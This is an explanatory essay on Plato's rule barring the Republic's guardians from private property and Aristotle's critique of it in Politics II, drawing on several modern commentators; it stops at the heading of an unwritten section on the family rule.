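# Plato's ban on private property and families for the guardians, and Aristotle's critique of it

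## Why Plato thought armed rulers needed more than a good education

Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), a philosophical dialogue from the first half of the fourth century BC, includes a plan for a city whose soldiers and rulers may own almost nothing and may not know which children are theirs. Plato's pupil Aristotle attacked both restrictions in the second book of his *Politics*, and philosophers still disagree about who was right. Plato intended the restrictions to solve a practical problem. A city needs people with weapons and the authority to use them, but those people could rob everyone else.

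### The city and its three classes

The main speaker is Socrates, Plato's teacher, whom Athens put to death in 399 BC. He narrates a long conversation, mostly with Plato's brothers Glaucon and Adeimantus, about whether it is always better to be just than unjust. Socrates introduces the city to help answer this question, because he expects justice to be easier to see in a city than in one person, as large letters are easier to read than small ones. Some readers have therefore doubted that Plato meant the city as a political proposal. But Socrates insists that such a city could exist in many passages, which are collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*. Aristotle treated the city as a proposal, though he usually argues with "Socrates" rather than with Plato by name.

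In Book II of the *Republic*, Socrates imagines how a city begins. People settle together because nobody can supply all his own needs, and they produce more and better goods when each sticks to the one job that suits him. Farmers, builders, weavers and traders can live like this in peace. Socrates introduces soldiers only after Glaucon objects that this life is fit for pigs and asks for couches, tables and proper dishes. Such luxuries require more land than the city has, so the citizens must seize some of their neighbours' territory, and the neighbours may want some of theirs. Socrates traces war to this "unlimited acquisition of wealth". Since fighting is a skilled trade like any other, the one-job principle means the city needs a professional army.

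The finished city has three classes. The producers are the farmers, craftsmen and traders, who own property and pay for everyone else's upkeep. The auxiliaries are the soldiers, who carry out the rulers' decisions. The rulers come from the same trained body as the auxiliaries. The two groups together are usually called "guardians", although at 414b Socrates reserves the word in its full sense for the rulers. (References like 414b follow the page numbers of a 1578 edition.) To get the citizens to accept the division, Socrates proposes a "noble lie": they are all children of the same earth, but the god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the auxiliaries, and iron and brass into the producers. Children usually have the same metal as their parents, but the rulers must demote a child of their own who has iron or brass and promote a producer's child who has gold or silver.

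### Raising and testing the guardians

A soldier has to be high-spirited, so Socrates asks how such people will avoid being savage to one another and to the citizens. "Not easily, by Zeus," says Glaucon. For a moment Socrates concedes that a good guardian looks impossible, because nobody seems able to be both gentle and fierce. Then he remembers that well-bred hounds are gentle to people they know, even those who have never done them a kindness, and fierce to strangers. The comparison shows that one animal can have both qualities, but not that anybody can produce the mixture in human beings at will, and Socrates goes straight on to ask how to bring the guardians up.

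Plato has Socrates propose educating the guardians in gymnastics and "music", which for the Greeks included poetry and stories. Socrates insists that both are for the soul. He argues that physical training alone makes people brutal, while music alone makes them soft and eventually feeble warriors. The right mix should make a guardian both brave and orderly.

Socrates then argues that the guardians who care most about the city should rule it (412c–414a). People care most for what they love, he says, and a person is most likely to love that "whose interests he supposed to coincide with his own", and so expects to prosper when it prospers and suffer when it suffers. The city should therefore pick those who have shown, all their lives, that they are the most eager to serve its interests and the least willing to act against them.

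The ideal ruler believes that the city's good is his own good, which is a more modest requirement than selflessness. But this belief can be false. A man with an estate to enlarge and sons to provide for has some interests that the city does not share, and the more clearly he sees this, the harder the belief is to keep. Socrates does not make this connection here, but it largely explains why he turns from choosing rulers to regulating how they live.

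He does say how a guardian might lose the conviction that he must do what is best for the city. People give up a false belief willingly, when they learn better. They lose a true one against their will, and Socrates describes the ways in what he admits is the language of tragedy:

- By theft, when an argument talks them out of the belief or time makes them forget it.
- By force, when pain or suffering makes them change their minds.
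- By sorcery, when pleasure charms them or fear terrifies them.

Plato sets a test for each. From childhood on, the candidates face tasks that are likely to make them forget the principle or fall for a deception, and then hard work, pain and contests. Finally, their examiners expose them to frightening situations and then to pleasures, much as trainers lead colts up to noise to see whether they shy. Anyone who comes through unspoiled as a boy, a youth and a man becomes a ruler, with rewards in life and a grand burial.

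The guardians' training is demanding, but it has two limits. First, the examiners can watch a young man among pleasures and dangers, but they cannot show him in advance what it is like to command the city's soldiers with nobody above him. Second, the tests select the rulers, who are the older guardians, but the younger guardians are already armed before they have completed the training.

### The watchdog passage

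At 416a–c, Socrates worries about those younger guardians, the auxiliaries. He has just imagined the guardians choosing a site for their camp from which they can put down rebellion inside the city and drive off enemies outside it. He says they will need houses, but those "of soldiers not of money-makers". Glaucon asks what the difference is.

Socrates replies by comparing the auxiliaries to a shepherd's dogs. He says nothing could be more shameful for a shepherd than to breed and keep dogs in such a way that "from indiscipline or hunger or some other evil condition" they attack the sheep and behave like wolves. Because the auxiliaries are stronger than the other citizens, the city must take every precaution against their turning from "benign assistants into savage masters". Indiscipline is a fault of upbringing, but hunger comes from how the dog lives, so a well-trained dog that nobody feeds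 is still a danger to the flock.

Socrates asks whether a really good education would not be the chief safeguard. Glaucon agrees that it would, and adds that the guardians have surely had one. Socrates replies that "we may not properly affirm" that. He will affirm only that they must have the right education, "whatever it is", if they are to be gentle to each other and to the people in their charge. This may be a hint that the course is unfinished, since later books add a long training in mathematics and philosophy for the rulers. Shorey, in a note to his translation of Plato, thinks it is mainly Plato's habitual refusal to dogmatize. On either reading, education remains the chief safeguard, but Socrates will not risk the city by assuming that it has worked. He adds that a thoughtful man would also give the guardians houses and possessions that neither get in the way of their work nor "incite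 them to wrong the other citizens".

The guardians' living conditions are therefore meant to protect their competence and to protect everybody else. Socrates illustrates the first purpose a little later with a potter (421d), who neglects his pots if he grows rich and makes worse ones if he is too poor to buy tools. Yet Socrates does not require potters to live as the guardians do. He says that cobblers who only pretend to be cobblers are no great danger to a city, but guardians who only seem to be guardians destroy it entirely. He therefore holds the guardians to a far stricter standard than anyone else.

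### What a guardian might want for himself

The Greek household, or *oikos*, contained most of what could tempt a guardian. The word covered the house and its land, the family and slaves who lived there, and the goods that would pass to the heirs. When Adeimantus lists what ordinary property owners enjoy (419a), he describes such a household: land, a fine big house with suitable furniture, private sacrifices to the gods, guests to entertain, and gold and silver. The head of a household also had children to set up in life and relatives who expected him to take their side. Each of these gave him a private stake, something he stood to gain or lose apart from the city he served.

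The Greeks called the appetite that makes such a stake dangerous *pleonexia*, which means wanting and taking more than one's share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* translates it as "greed" and explains that it can mean wanting more than one has, more than one's neighbour has, more than one is entitled to, and finally all there is. In Book I of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus, a visiting teacher of rhetoric, defends it openly. He argues that every regime makes laws that benefit the people in power and then calls obedience to those laws justice. He assumes that wealth and power are the goods worth having and that one person can have more of them only if another has less. If he is right about that, rulers and citizens are natural competitors, and armed rulers have every reason to prey on the citizens they are supposed to protect.

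The Greeks also feared faction (*stasis*), a division inside a city that can end in civil war. Plato had seen it in 404 BC, when he was in his twenties and thirty men with Spartan backing took control of Athens. They put citizens and resident foreigners to death, some of them for their property. In Book V Socrates can think of no greater evil for a city than whatever divides it and makes it many instead of one. He and Glaucon agree that in other cities many rulers regard some of their colleagues as their own people and others as outsiders. Household loyalties can therefore divide the rulers from one another as well as from the people they rule.

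"Corruption" here has two senses. An official is corrupt if he uses the power entrusted to him for private gain, like the dog that eats the flock. A guardian is also corrupt if he has lost the conviction that the common good comes first, which the tests of 412c–414a are meant to detect. One failure often leads to the other, but not always. A ruler might abandon his duty because of a clever argument and gain nothing by it, and taking away his land would not have prevented this. Rules about property and family change what a guardian can gain or lose, so they protect his conviction only insofar as the pleasures and fears that would weaken it come from those things.

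### The two rules and their first critic

The property rule, which bans guardians from owning anything beyond necessities, comes directly after the watchdog passage, at 416d–417b. The family rule bans private marriage and keeps parents and children from knowing one another. Socrates first mentions it in passing in Book IV, with a proverb about friends having everything in common (423e–424a). At the start of Book V his companions make him explain it, and he gives the full version at 457c–461e, after arguing that women can be guardians and should share the work of ruling and fighting.

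Both rules apply only to the guardians. Socrates says this explicitly about property but is less explicit about families, and Aristotle complained that he never settled whether the farmers, too, were to share their wives and children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly takes the family rule to cover only the guardians, because Socrates has them in mind whenever he defends it.

Aristotle begins the second book of the *Politics* by explaining that he examines other people's ideal cities because every constitution he knows of is faulty. Citizens must share at least the land they live on, he says, so the question is whether they should share everything that can be shared or only some things. Chapters 2 to 4 discuss Plato's ban on families and the unity he hoped it would produce, and chapter 5 discusses property. Lockwood, in *Politics II*, says this critique is the longest analysis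 in the book, at about a fifth of its lines. Scholars have long disagreed about whether it is fair. Lockwood calls a 1920s study by Bornemann the landmark attack on Aristotle's treatment of Plato, and lists Mayhew, Stalley and Simpson among those who have since defended many of Aristotle's remarks.

Plato and Aristotle want much the same thing. Aristotle calls friendship (*philia*) "the greatest good of states" and their protection against revolutions, and he credits Socrates with prizing the unity that friendship creates. But they disagree about how to achieve it. In chapter 5, Aristotle finds it strange that a man who has designed an education to make the city virtuous should expect to improve it by regulations of this sort rather than by philosophy, customs and laws, such as those that set up common meals in Sparta and Crete.

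Plato is not inconsistent in adding these rules to the guardians' education, because Socrates put education first and said he could not vouch for the result. A stronger objection is that the guardians hardly need the rules if their education works, and if it fails, it is hard to see who would make them keep the rules, since they hold all the weapons. Plato's best reply is that education may only partly succeed. A mostly loyal guardian with no estate to enlarge and no son to promote may never face a temptation he could not resist.

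## The property rule: what guardians may own and how they are paid

Socrates sets out the property rule in one speech (416d–417b), directly after the watchdog passage. He lists five provisions and then predicts what would happen if the guardians acquired land and money.

### The five provisions

Socrates begins by allowing a guardian no private property "save the indispensable". He doesn't say what is indispensable, but clothes presumably qualify, and the end of the speech rules out land, houses and coin. A corrupt official often uses his power to enlarge something he already owns, such as a farm, and a guardian owns nothing of the kind.

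No guardian may have a house or storeroom that others cannot enter whenever they like. This makes it hard to hide bribes or other secret wealth. Socrates says the doors must be open to "all", but he leaves it unclear whether this includes the producers. If only guardians may enter, they can catch a single thief among them, but nobody will catch them if they all take part.

The other citizens supply the guardians' food as wages for guarding the city. They provide as much as sober and brave "athletes of war" need for the year, with no surplus and no shortfall. This is meant to keep hunger from turning the guardians against the citizens, as it can turn a dog against its sheep, while leaving them nothing to save, lend or trade. When Adeimantus complains that the guardians look like hired mercenaries, Socrates strengthens the complaint by adding that they work for their board and get no money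 on top, so they cannot take a private trip or buy presents for a mistress (420a).

Socrates calls the stipend "agreed", but he does not say how the guardians and producers reach the agreement. The producers have no army, so they could hardly refuse if the guardians demanded more. The stipend's upper limit therefore depends on the guardians' restraint, which Socrates said he could not take for granted.

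The guardians must also eat at a common mess and live together like soldiers on campaign, as the Spartans did. They therefore cannot display wealth at their own tables or win followers by feeding them, as rich Greeks could, and they would soon notice if a colleague developed expensive tastes.

The last and strictest provision bars guardians from touching gold or silver, wearing it, drinking from it or even being under the same roof with it. Shorey remarks that Socrates treats the metal like a polluted murderer. Socrates gives a religious reason for the ban. The guardians already have divine gold in their souls, and they must not contaminate it with human gold, which has led to many impious deeds.

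There is also a practical reason for the rule, which Aristotle explains best. *Public and Private Ownership in Plato and Aristotle* (Thakkar, 2021) summarises his argument from the first book of the *Politics*. Goods such as food and shoes are useful up to a point, and a sensible household stops acquiring them when it has enough. Someone who mistakes money for wealth itself has no such stopping point. A year's supply of barley leaves little room for *pleonexia* (greed), but coins don't spoil and a person can always use more of them.

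A total ban is also easier to apply than a limit, because nobody has to argue about how much gold is too much. Thakkar sees a slippery-slope argument here, that even a little private property would corrupt a guardian completely. He concedes that this may seem melodramatic and that one might look for safeguards instead. On Thakkar's reading, Socrates rejects any such compromise because the stakes are too high. The guardians can restrain a greedy potter, but nobody has the power to restrain the guardians.

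### From householders to masters

Socrates ends the speech by warning that guardians who acquired land, houses and coin of their own would first become "house-holders and farmers instead of guardians" (417a–b). This is partly because cultivating land and managing a house take time. In Book V (465b–c) he lists some of the troubles a guardian escapes, including borrowing, defaulting on debts and finding money for wives and slaves to spend on housekeeping. A soldier with such worries would have two jobs, which violates the city's founding principle that each person should have one.

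Property would also affect a guardian's judgement in his proper work. Thakkar explains this with Socrates' claim in Book I that a doctor, strictly speaking, is someone who treats the sick, and that earning fees is a separate skill. Thakkar imagines two dentists, one who chooses treatments by what will relieve the patient's pain and another who chooses them by what will pay. They may often choose the same treatment, because a good reputation brings in customers. But patients cannot easily tell whether a tooth had to come out, so the second dentist has a reason to perform an unnecessary operation when it would be profitable and safe to conceal. A guardian with a farm is in a similar position when he decides where the army should camp or whose land the city should defend first.

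The householders would then turn from helpers of their fellow citizens into their "enemies and masters". Socrates gives no argument for this step, which is the weakest in his reasoning. Many Greek soldiers owned farms without enslaving their neighbours, but they made up a large part of the citizen body, whereas the guardians are a small class with a monopoly of organised force. A guardian could take a neighbour's field that an ordinary farmer would have to buy or win in court. This makes the step plausible for a greedy guardian, though not for one who is content with a small farm. In Book VIII, Socrates describes how greed spreads among men with private treasure, who watch and copy one another until most of them think the same way (550d–e).

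Finally, the masters and the citizens would hate each other. The masters would spend their lives "plotting and being plotted against", fearing the people inside the walls far more than any foreign enemy, and would be too busy protecting themselves to protect the city. Socrates later describes the same trouble among the rulers of an oligarchy, a city governed by the rich (551d–e). In wartime they must either arm the poor, whom they fear more than the enemy, or go into battle with hardly any men.

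Socrates says that this course leads the guardians, as well as the city, close to shipwreck. This gives them a selfish reason to keep the rule, which may help with guardians whose education has only partly worked. It won't help much with a man who expects to get rich now and thinks the ruin will come only under his successors.

Thakkar gives a partial answer to the question of who would make armed men obey. He thinks the ban works partly as a warning. A genuine guardian would not want to profit from his position, so if one proposes relaxing the ban, his colleagues learn that something is wrong with him. Thakkar admits that by then it may be too late. The ban also works through habit, since guardians who live for years without money may lose some of their interest in it. Both effects depend on most of the guardians still being sound, and the warning would not help if the other guardians all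 wanted the money too.

### Why the stipend has a floor and a ceiling

In Book IV, Socrates argues that both wealth and poverty spoil craftsmen (421d–422a). A potter's work suffers if he is either rich or poor, and a poor potter also teaches his sons and apprentices badly. Socrates then extends the point to the city. Wealth brings luxury and idleness, poverty brings meanness and bad work, and both bring "innovation", Shorey's translation of a Greek word that also covers the desire for revolution.

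Socrates regards the guardians as craftsmen whose product is the safety and freedom of the city. This explains why he wants their stipend to meet their needs exactly. A half-starved auxiliary fights badly and is tempted to rob people, while a rich one neglects his training. But a potter can work well at many levels of income, as long as he avoids the extremes, and Socrates allows the guardians no such range. The argument about craftsmanship justifies a decent, modest salary, which could be paid in silver. To justify banning the guardians from touching silver, Socrates needs the further argument that they are more dangerous than potters.

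Adeimantus asks how a city with no wealth could fight a rich one. Socrates answers that one trained boxer can beat two fat men who know nothing about boxing. He also suggests that the city could send envoys to one of two hostile cities, explain that its own people may not use gold or silver, and offer all the spoils in return for an alliance against the other. He argues that no one would choose to fight lean, tough dogs when he could join them against fat sheep. The property rule thus gives the city a diplomatic advantage, at least until the other city is defeated.

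### How the rule breaks down

In Book VIII, Plato describes how the rule fails (547b–548b). The trouble starts with a generation of guardians who have mixed metals in their souls. Those with iron and bronze want land, houses and money, while those with gold and silver try to pull the city back to its old ways. They compromise by dividing the land and houses among themselves and enslaving the producers, whose freedom they used to protect. The result is timocracy, a regime of ambitious soldiers who value honour above all and closely resemble the Spartans. These men keep the common meals and still stay out of farming and trade, but they now have walled private houses and storerooms full of hidden gold. Since they may not own money openly, they enjoy it in secret, "running away from the law as boys from a father" (trans. Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*). Socrates blames an education that relied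 on force and neglected argument and philosophy. In Book III property corrupts the guardians, but in Book VIII some of them are already corrupt and go looking for property, so Plato evidently believed that the influence runs both ways. If so, the property rule can slow the decline of good guardians, but it cannot make good ones out of men who already love money, and they will keep whichever parts of it they can tolerate.

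### Is this communism?

Plato's ban on private property applies only to the guardians. Socrates says that they "only of all the dwellers in the city" may not handle gold and silver, which implies that everybody else may. He also describes a potter who might grow rich or lack the money for tools, and neither could happen unless the potter had an income and possessions of his own. The guardians eat what the producers supply, so the producers must control the harvest. Many readers, including Shorey, call the scheme communism, which wrongly suggests that the citizens own the land and workshops together. Shorey describes it as mainly a device for keeping rulers disinterested.

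The producers' property is not entirely secure, however, because the guardians must keep both wealth and poverty out of the city and could hardly do so without interfering in what people own. Thakkar infers that the city would probably have a law, like one Socrates recommends in Book VIII, to stop people from doing whatever they like with their property. But he points out that Socrates never transfers the land, or anything else denied to the guardians, to the city as a whole.

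Aristotle nevertheless spends most of chapter 5 of *Politics* II attacking common ownership in general. Müller (2016), in *The Politics of Aristotle's Criticism of Plato's Republic*, calls the communism of property a thesis that Plato "does not seem to hold". He says this in passing, in a paper about Aristotle's polemical style, and does not argue for it. Whether he is right depends on whose property he means, because Socrates does have the guardians share a few things. Four passages bear on the question:

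- At 416d Socrates forbids private property beyond necessities and closed houses. He takes things away from individual guardians here, but he does not give the group an estate.
- At 423e–424a he quotes the proverb that friends have everything in common. This sounds like a general principle, but he applies it to women, marriage and children. Adeimantus takes it the same way when he brings it up again at 449c.
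- At 464b–c he recalls that the guardians have no houses, land or other possessions of their own, and says that they receive their wages from the other citizens and spend them in common. A few lines later he says that they have nothing private except their bodies and share everything else.
- At 543b he recalls that their dwellings contain nothing private and are common to all of them. He adds that they have none of the things ordinary people own and get a year's keep as their pay.

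The last two passages show that the guardians have their housing and provisions in common, so Müller's remark is too strong if he means it to cover them. But "everything else" is very little, since the guardians have no farms, mines or workshops, and no common treasury of gold. They are more like monks who live on donations than members of a collective farm.

Aristotle complains that Plato left the producers' position vague (1264a11–17). If the farmers share everything too, he asks, how will they differ from the guardians? If they keep their own families and property, he says, the city will really be two cities, hostile to each other. In *The communism of property*, Mayhew (1995) reports that he had argued two years earlier, in *Aristotle on the Extent of the Communism in Plato's Republic*, that Plato really is unclear on this point. He accepts that Aristotle then proceeds as if the lower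 class held its property in common, and suggests that this may have given Aristotle a better starting point for his own views. Mayhew thinks Aristotle's real target was probably any system of common property, and that the *Republic* gave him an occasion to discuss it.

Some of Plato's language does support this defence. Adeimantus speaks of the whole city as having no wealth, and Socrates' imaginary envoys say that gold and silver are unlawful for "us". Taken alone, these lines would suggest that the rule covers everyone in the city.

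But they come only a few pages after Socrates has restricted the ban on gold to the guardians. A 1999 review of Mayhew's *Aristotle's Criticism of Plato's Republic* separates two questions that Mayhew runs together. Plato says too little to rule out that the producers share some property or some of the work of raising children. But Aristotle asks whether they have everything in common, as the guardians do, and in the *Republic* they clearly do not. The review adds that Aristotle seems to know this, since elsewhere in the same critique he assumes that the producers have private families. This is the better reading. Plato can fairly be blamed for neglecting the producers, who are most of the city, but his silence about their daily lives does not mean he proposed to abolish their property.

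Aristotle's objections to common ownership therefore apply directly only to the guardians' housing, provisions and meals. His arguments that people need their own property to live well are a more serious problem for Plato, because the guardians have almost none.

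## Aristotle's case for private ownership with common use

Aristotle discusses property in the fifth chapter of *Politics* II (1262b37–1263b29), after saying that it is a separate question from wives and children. He argues that citizens should own things privately but let one another use them. Lockwood points out that this part of the chapter never mentions Socrates' proposal, and reads it as an independent inquiry into how the best city should arrange property. That makes the passage awkward as a criticism of Plato. Aristotle has citizens in general in mind, including those who work their own land, whereas the guardians are a small paid class who do not farm, so only some of his arguments apply to them.

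### Who owns the field and who eats the harvest

Aristotle considers three arrangements. People can own their plots separately but put the produce into a common stock, as he says some nations do. They can hold and farm the land together but divide the harvest for private use, as he has heard some non-Greek peoples do. Or they can share both the land and the harvest.

Aristotle leaves private ownership with private use out of his list of possible property arrangements, although Lockwood says this was the usual arrangement in Greek cities then. Miller (1986), in *Aristotle on Property Rights*, notices the same gap and concludes that Aristotle is not defending unqualified privatisation. Aristotle presents his proposal as the present system improved by good customs and laws, but Lockwood thinks it would have been a radical change.

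The guardians don't fit any of the three arrangements, because they live on wages from land that the producers own. Aristotle comes close to admitting how much this matters. He says the case is "different and easier to deal with" when the farmers are not the owners, and that the trouble starts when people till the ground for themselves. The remark doesn't describe Plato's city exactly, since the farmers there do own the land, as Aristotle acknowledges later in the chapter. But his reasoning still helps Plato, because the quarrels arise among people who farm together over who did the work, and the guardians don't farm.

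Miller finds five tests in the passage. A good arrangement should avoid quarrels, encourage people to take care of things, suit friendship, allow the natural pleasures of self-love and make generosity possible. He thinks Aristotle is comparing the options rather than trying to prove that only one is acceptable. Failing one test would therefore not rule out Plato's scheme, but on Miller's reading it fails every test except friendship.

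### Quarrels and neglect

Aristotle argues that if people share the work and the produce, those who work hard and get little will resent those who do little and get a lot. This is a good objection to a collective farm. Guardians might feel some of the same resentment, since an auxiliary who spent the winter on the frontier gets no more to eat than one who stayed in the city. But their stipend is fixed, so a lazy guardian does not reduce what the others receive.

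The producers have more to resent, because they feed people who never farm. Aristotle predicts that farmers who own their land and pay a tribute will be harder to manage than the helots, the serfs who worked the Spartans' land. This is a fair worry about Plato's city, but it is about taxation, since the farmers would have to pay even if each guardian took his share home to a private house.

Aristotle also argues that people find it hard to live together and share everything, especially property. He says that fellow travellers usually fall out over trifles, and that we get angriest with the servants we deal with most often. The guardians eat and live together all their lives, so this argument does apply to them. But his examples suggest that the trouble comes largely from constant contact, since a master and his servant own nothing jointly. Giving the guardians private farms would not stop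 them from quarrelling at the common table. Aristotle wants to keep common tables too, and Thakkar notes that he would set aside public land in his ideal city to support them.

Thakkar doubts that the guardians would spend much time disagreeing over things they care so little about. Socrates says that true rulers are rich in something better than gold (521a), and that philosophers think little of ordinary pleasures (581d–e). This is plausible for an elderly philosopher but less so for the auxiliaries, young soldiers who never get the philosophical training and can easily quarrel over something as minor as a blanket.

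Aristotle also says that private owners "make more progress" because each attends to his own business. Some modern commentators compare this with the economic argument that ownership gives producers an incentive to be efficient. Miller thinks it has more to do with authority, in that a person looks after a thing better when its use is up to him, because he can't assume that somebody else is looking after it. On either reading, the argument matters most for farms and workshops, which Plato leaves in private hands. Thakkar replies that although the guardians may neglect their lodgings, they ought to be attending to their subjects anyway. Neglecting weapons is more serious, since a neglected shield can get someone killed. But if Miller is right, the city could make each soldier responsible for one shield without giving him the right to sell it.

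### Private ownership with common use

Aristotle proposes instead that "property should be private, but the use of it common". He supports this with the proverb Socrates used, that friends have everything in common, but applies it to how good people treat their belongings. An owner puts some things at his friends' disposal and shares the use of other things with them.

Aristotle's evidence comes mainly from Sparta. The Spartans use one another's slaves, horses and dogs as if they were their own, and when they run short of food on a journey they take what they need from the fields. Later in the *Politics* he praises the citizens of Tarentum, a Greek city in southern Italy, who won the goodwill of the poor by letting them use their property. He infers that other cities could adopt common use, and he says the legislator's special task is to give people the right disposition for this.

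Aristotle doesn't explain why common use wouldn't cause the same quarrels as common ownership. Miller suggests an answer based on Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which treats a thing as someone's own when it is up to him whether to sell it or give it away, and treats his possession as secure when its use is up to him. Suppose two neighbours want the same horse on the same morning. If one of them owns it, he can settle the dispute by lending it or refusing, but if they own it jointly, neither has the authority to do so.

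This reading is sensible, but the Spartan travellers don't fit it very well. They apparently take food without asking the owner. If custom obliges him to accept this, he doesn't fully control the use of his crop. If he can forbid it, a traveller may go hungry, and they have something to quarrel about. Common use probably works best when owners hardly ever refuse, which takes a good deal of virtue.

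Thakkar says a city could make owners share by confiscating the property of anyone who refused, but he thinks Aristotle would reject this because generosity has to be voluntary. He cites a 1993 article by Mayhew in support. Aristotle therefore has to rely on education, although Plato proposed the ban on private property because education might fail. Thakkar concludes that Aristotle is in a certain sense the more utopian of the two.

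Neill (2007) argues that Aristotle's position contains a deeper conflict, because the *Nicomachean Ethics* treats egocentrism as a vice that training can remove, while the *Politics* treats self-centredness as a lasting and useful part of human psychology. If training can focus people's attention on public projects, Neill says, private property is hardly necessary. He draws the contrast too sharply, since Aristotle also condemns selfishness in this chapter of the *Politics*. But his argument still bears on common use, because if education can teach an owner to share his horse freely, it is not obvious why it couldn't teach guardians to look after a horse they share.

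### The pleasure of having something of one's own

Aristotle thinks a man takes immeasurably more pleasure in a thing when he feels it is his own. He traces this to self-love, which he says nature gave us for a purpose. He does not want to encourage selfishness, which he defines as loving oneself too much, as a miser loves money too much. He adds that helping friends, guests and companions is a very great pleasure, which only someone with private property can have.

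This objection applies directly to the guardians, who have no house or money and hardly anything to give a guest. Thakkar accepts for the sake of argument that ownership increases pleasure, but he doubts that people need that pleasure to live well. Plato can therefore admit that the property rule deprives the guardians of it, and decide that a safer city is worth the loss.

Miller's interpretation makes the objection more serious. He connects the passage with Aristotle's view that a good man loves the rational part of himself most and expresses this self-love by acting on his own judgement. Private property gives him room to do so. On this reading, the auxiliaries lose more than the rulers do, because rulers can still use their judgement in governing the city, while auxiliaries carry out other people's decisions and can decide very little in their barracks.

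Aristotle also says that nearly everyone loves money to some extent. He says this to defend ordinary self-love, but it is another reason to worry, as Plato did, about putting soldiers in charge of other people's wealth.

### Does generosity require private property?

According to Aristotle, sharing everything destroys two virtues. One is self-restraint towards other men's wives, which concerns the family rule. The other is generosity, or "liberality" in Jowett's translation. Aristotle deals with it in a couple of sentences, which Miller fills out using his account of voluntary choice. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

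1. A good city makes it possible for its citizens to exercise the virtues.
2. Generosity is a virtue, and people exercise it by using property and giving it away.
3. An act is generous only if the giver does it voluntarily and by choice.
4. A person can choose to give something away only if its use and disposal are up to him.
5. If its use and disposal are up to him, it is his private property.
6. Therefore, a good city lets its citizens have private property.

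If the argument works, Plato's rules would stop the guardians from exercising a virtue that is open to any farmer, even though he wants them to be the best people in the city.

Thakkar offers two counterexamples. A guardian can give part of his dinner to a hungrier colleague, even though the food came from the common stock. He can also be generous without using property, for instance by spending time with someone who is lonely. Thakkar refers readers to a 1991 essay by Terence Irwin, a leading critic of Aristotle's defence of private property.

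A defender of Aristotle could reply that the dinner belongs to the guardian once it is on his plate. This preserves the link between generosity and ownership, but it does not help Aristotle much against Plato. Socrates allows the guardians to own necessities, so on this view they have enough private property to be generous. They can't give much, but Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (1120b7–11) that generosity is relative to the giver's means, and that a person who gives less may be more generous if he has less to give.

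The lonely colleague is a less decisive case, because Aristotle defines generosity as a virtue concerned with property and could classify kindness with one's time as something else. Thakkar asks why anyone should accept such a narrow definition. Miller can partly answer him. He follows John Cooper, another scholar of Aristotle, in holding that Aristotle counts external goods as essential to some virtuous activities, and that happiness consists in such activities. On this reading, a city that removes the goods also removes the activities that require them, and other kinds of kindness do not restore those activities. Miller would still need a further argument to show that someone who shares his food and is kind in every other way cannot live well.

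Other substitutes for ownership are less convincing. The city might let each guardian give away a certain amount from the common store. He would have a real choice, but he would sacrifice nothing, because he could not have kept the goods for himself. The shared dinner is a better reply to Aristotle because the guardian gives up part of his own ration.

Mayhew gives a broader defence in *Aristotle's Criticism of Plato's Republic*. He argues that, for Aristotle, citizens are not mere parts of a city and need a fairly high degree of independence to live the best life. It is therefore better to let them own property and teach them to use it properly than to seek good results through laws controlling property. The guardians clearly lack this independence, since their rations are fixed and anyone may enter their homes. That would be a strong reason to reject the property rule for most citizens,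 but it is a weaker one for the guardians, because Plato fears what armed men will do if they have interests independent of the city's.

I think Aristotle's argument about generosity shows that Plato's ban on private property would leave the guardians with little to give, and that this is a real loss. It doesn't show that they couldn't be generous.

### Wickedness as the real cause

Aristotle then tries to explain why people find common property attractive. They hear somebody blame private property for existing evils, such as lawsuits over contracts, convictions for perjury and flattery of the rich, and they imagine that without it everyone would be friends. Socrates makes a similar promise at 464d–465c, where he says that the guardians will have no lawsuits against one another because they own nothing but their bodies. Aristotle replies that these evils come from "the wickedness of human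 nature", or "vice" in Müller's translation.

Aristotle's best argument in the chapter may be that lawsuits and perjury come from bad character rather than from private property. A lawsuit over a debt usually requires a debtor who won't pay or a creditor who claims too much, and perjury requires someone willing to lie under oath. Most people who own property never do these things, and taking property away from those who do would not make them honest. A guardian who would have lied to get a field might lie to get a promotion instead. Plato agrees in part, since in Book VIII of the Republic the guardians who start wanting land and money are those with the wrong metals in their souls.

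Aristotle supports his claim by arguing that people who own things in common quarrel much more than separate owners do, but that we notice few such quarrels because there are so few co-owners. He is comparing rates rather than totals. Suppose a district has 1,000 separate owners and 20 co-owners, and that in one year 100 of the separate owners and 8 of the co-owners quarrel over property. The rate is 40 per cent among co-owners and only 10 per cent among separate owners. A casual observer might still blame private property, because more than nine in ten of the people who quarrelled are separate owners.

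Aristotle is right that the rates of quarrelling matter, but he gives no figures, and the people he has seen may not be much like the guardians. Brothers who inherit a farm together, for example, did not choose each other as partners, and each may want to take as much from it as he can. The guardians have trained together since childhood and have no farm to divide. His comparison also does not show whether rulers without property are less likely to rob the people they rule, which was Plato's main concern.

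If the co-owners in the example are no more wicked than their neighbours, wickedness cannot explain why they quarrel four times as often, so the way they hold their property must make a difference. Aristotle could reasonably reply that sharing merely gives wicked or irritable people more occasions to quarrel. But Plato can likewise say that private estates give corrupt rulers more occasions to do wrong.

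### Plato's reply

Plato's property rule could prevent some thefts and abuses even if Aristotle is entirely right about where wickedness comes from, so Plato does not need to claim that property is the root cause of wrongdoing. If a dishonest steward is stealing grain, taking away his key to the storeroom protects the grain even though it does not improve his character. Thakkar complains that Aristotle never answers this part of Socrates' case, the claim that the guardians need the ban to keep them from turning into moneymakers.

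Elsewhere Aristotle himself accepts that laws can prevent wrongdoing by removing the occasion for it, without curing anyone of wickedness. He says that the most important thing in any constitution is to arrange the laws so that nobody can profit from holding office (1308b32–34). He would have outgoing officials hand over public money in front of all the citizens and deposit copies of the accounts with several groups. In discussing another reformer's plan for equal estates, he also says that decent people should learn not to want more than their share and that base people should be unable to get it (1267b7–9).

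The disagreement is therefore partly about how much to restrict rulers to prevent abuse of office. Aristotle's accounting rules would catch an official who embezzled money, but Thakkar objects that they would not catch rulers who kept honest books while running the city for their own benefit. Plato's ban would take away the estates that such rulers might favour. But it would also deny the guardians nearly all of the freedom Aristotle's officials have to keep their homes and help their friends, even if the guardians would never have abused it.

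That is a lot to give up, and Plato does not ask the producers to do the same. Aristotle complains later in the chapter that they will therefore still have the same lawsuits and quarrels as people in other cities. They probably will, but they can at least take their lawsuits to the guardians, who act as judges (433e).

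## The family rule: arranged unions, shared nurseries and unknown parents

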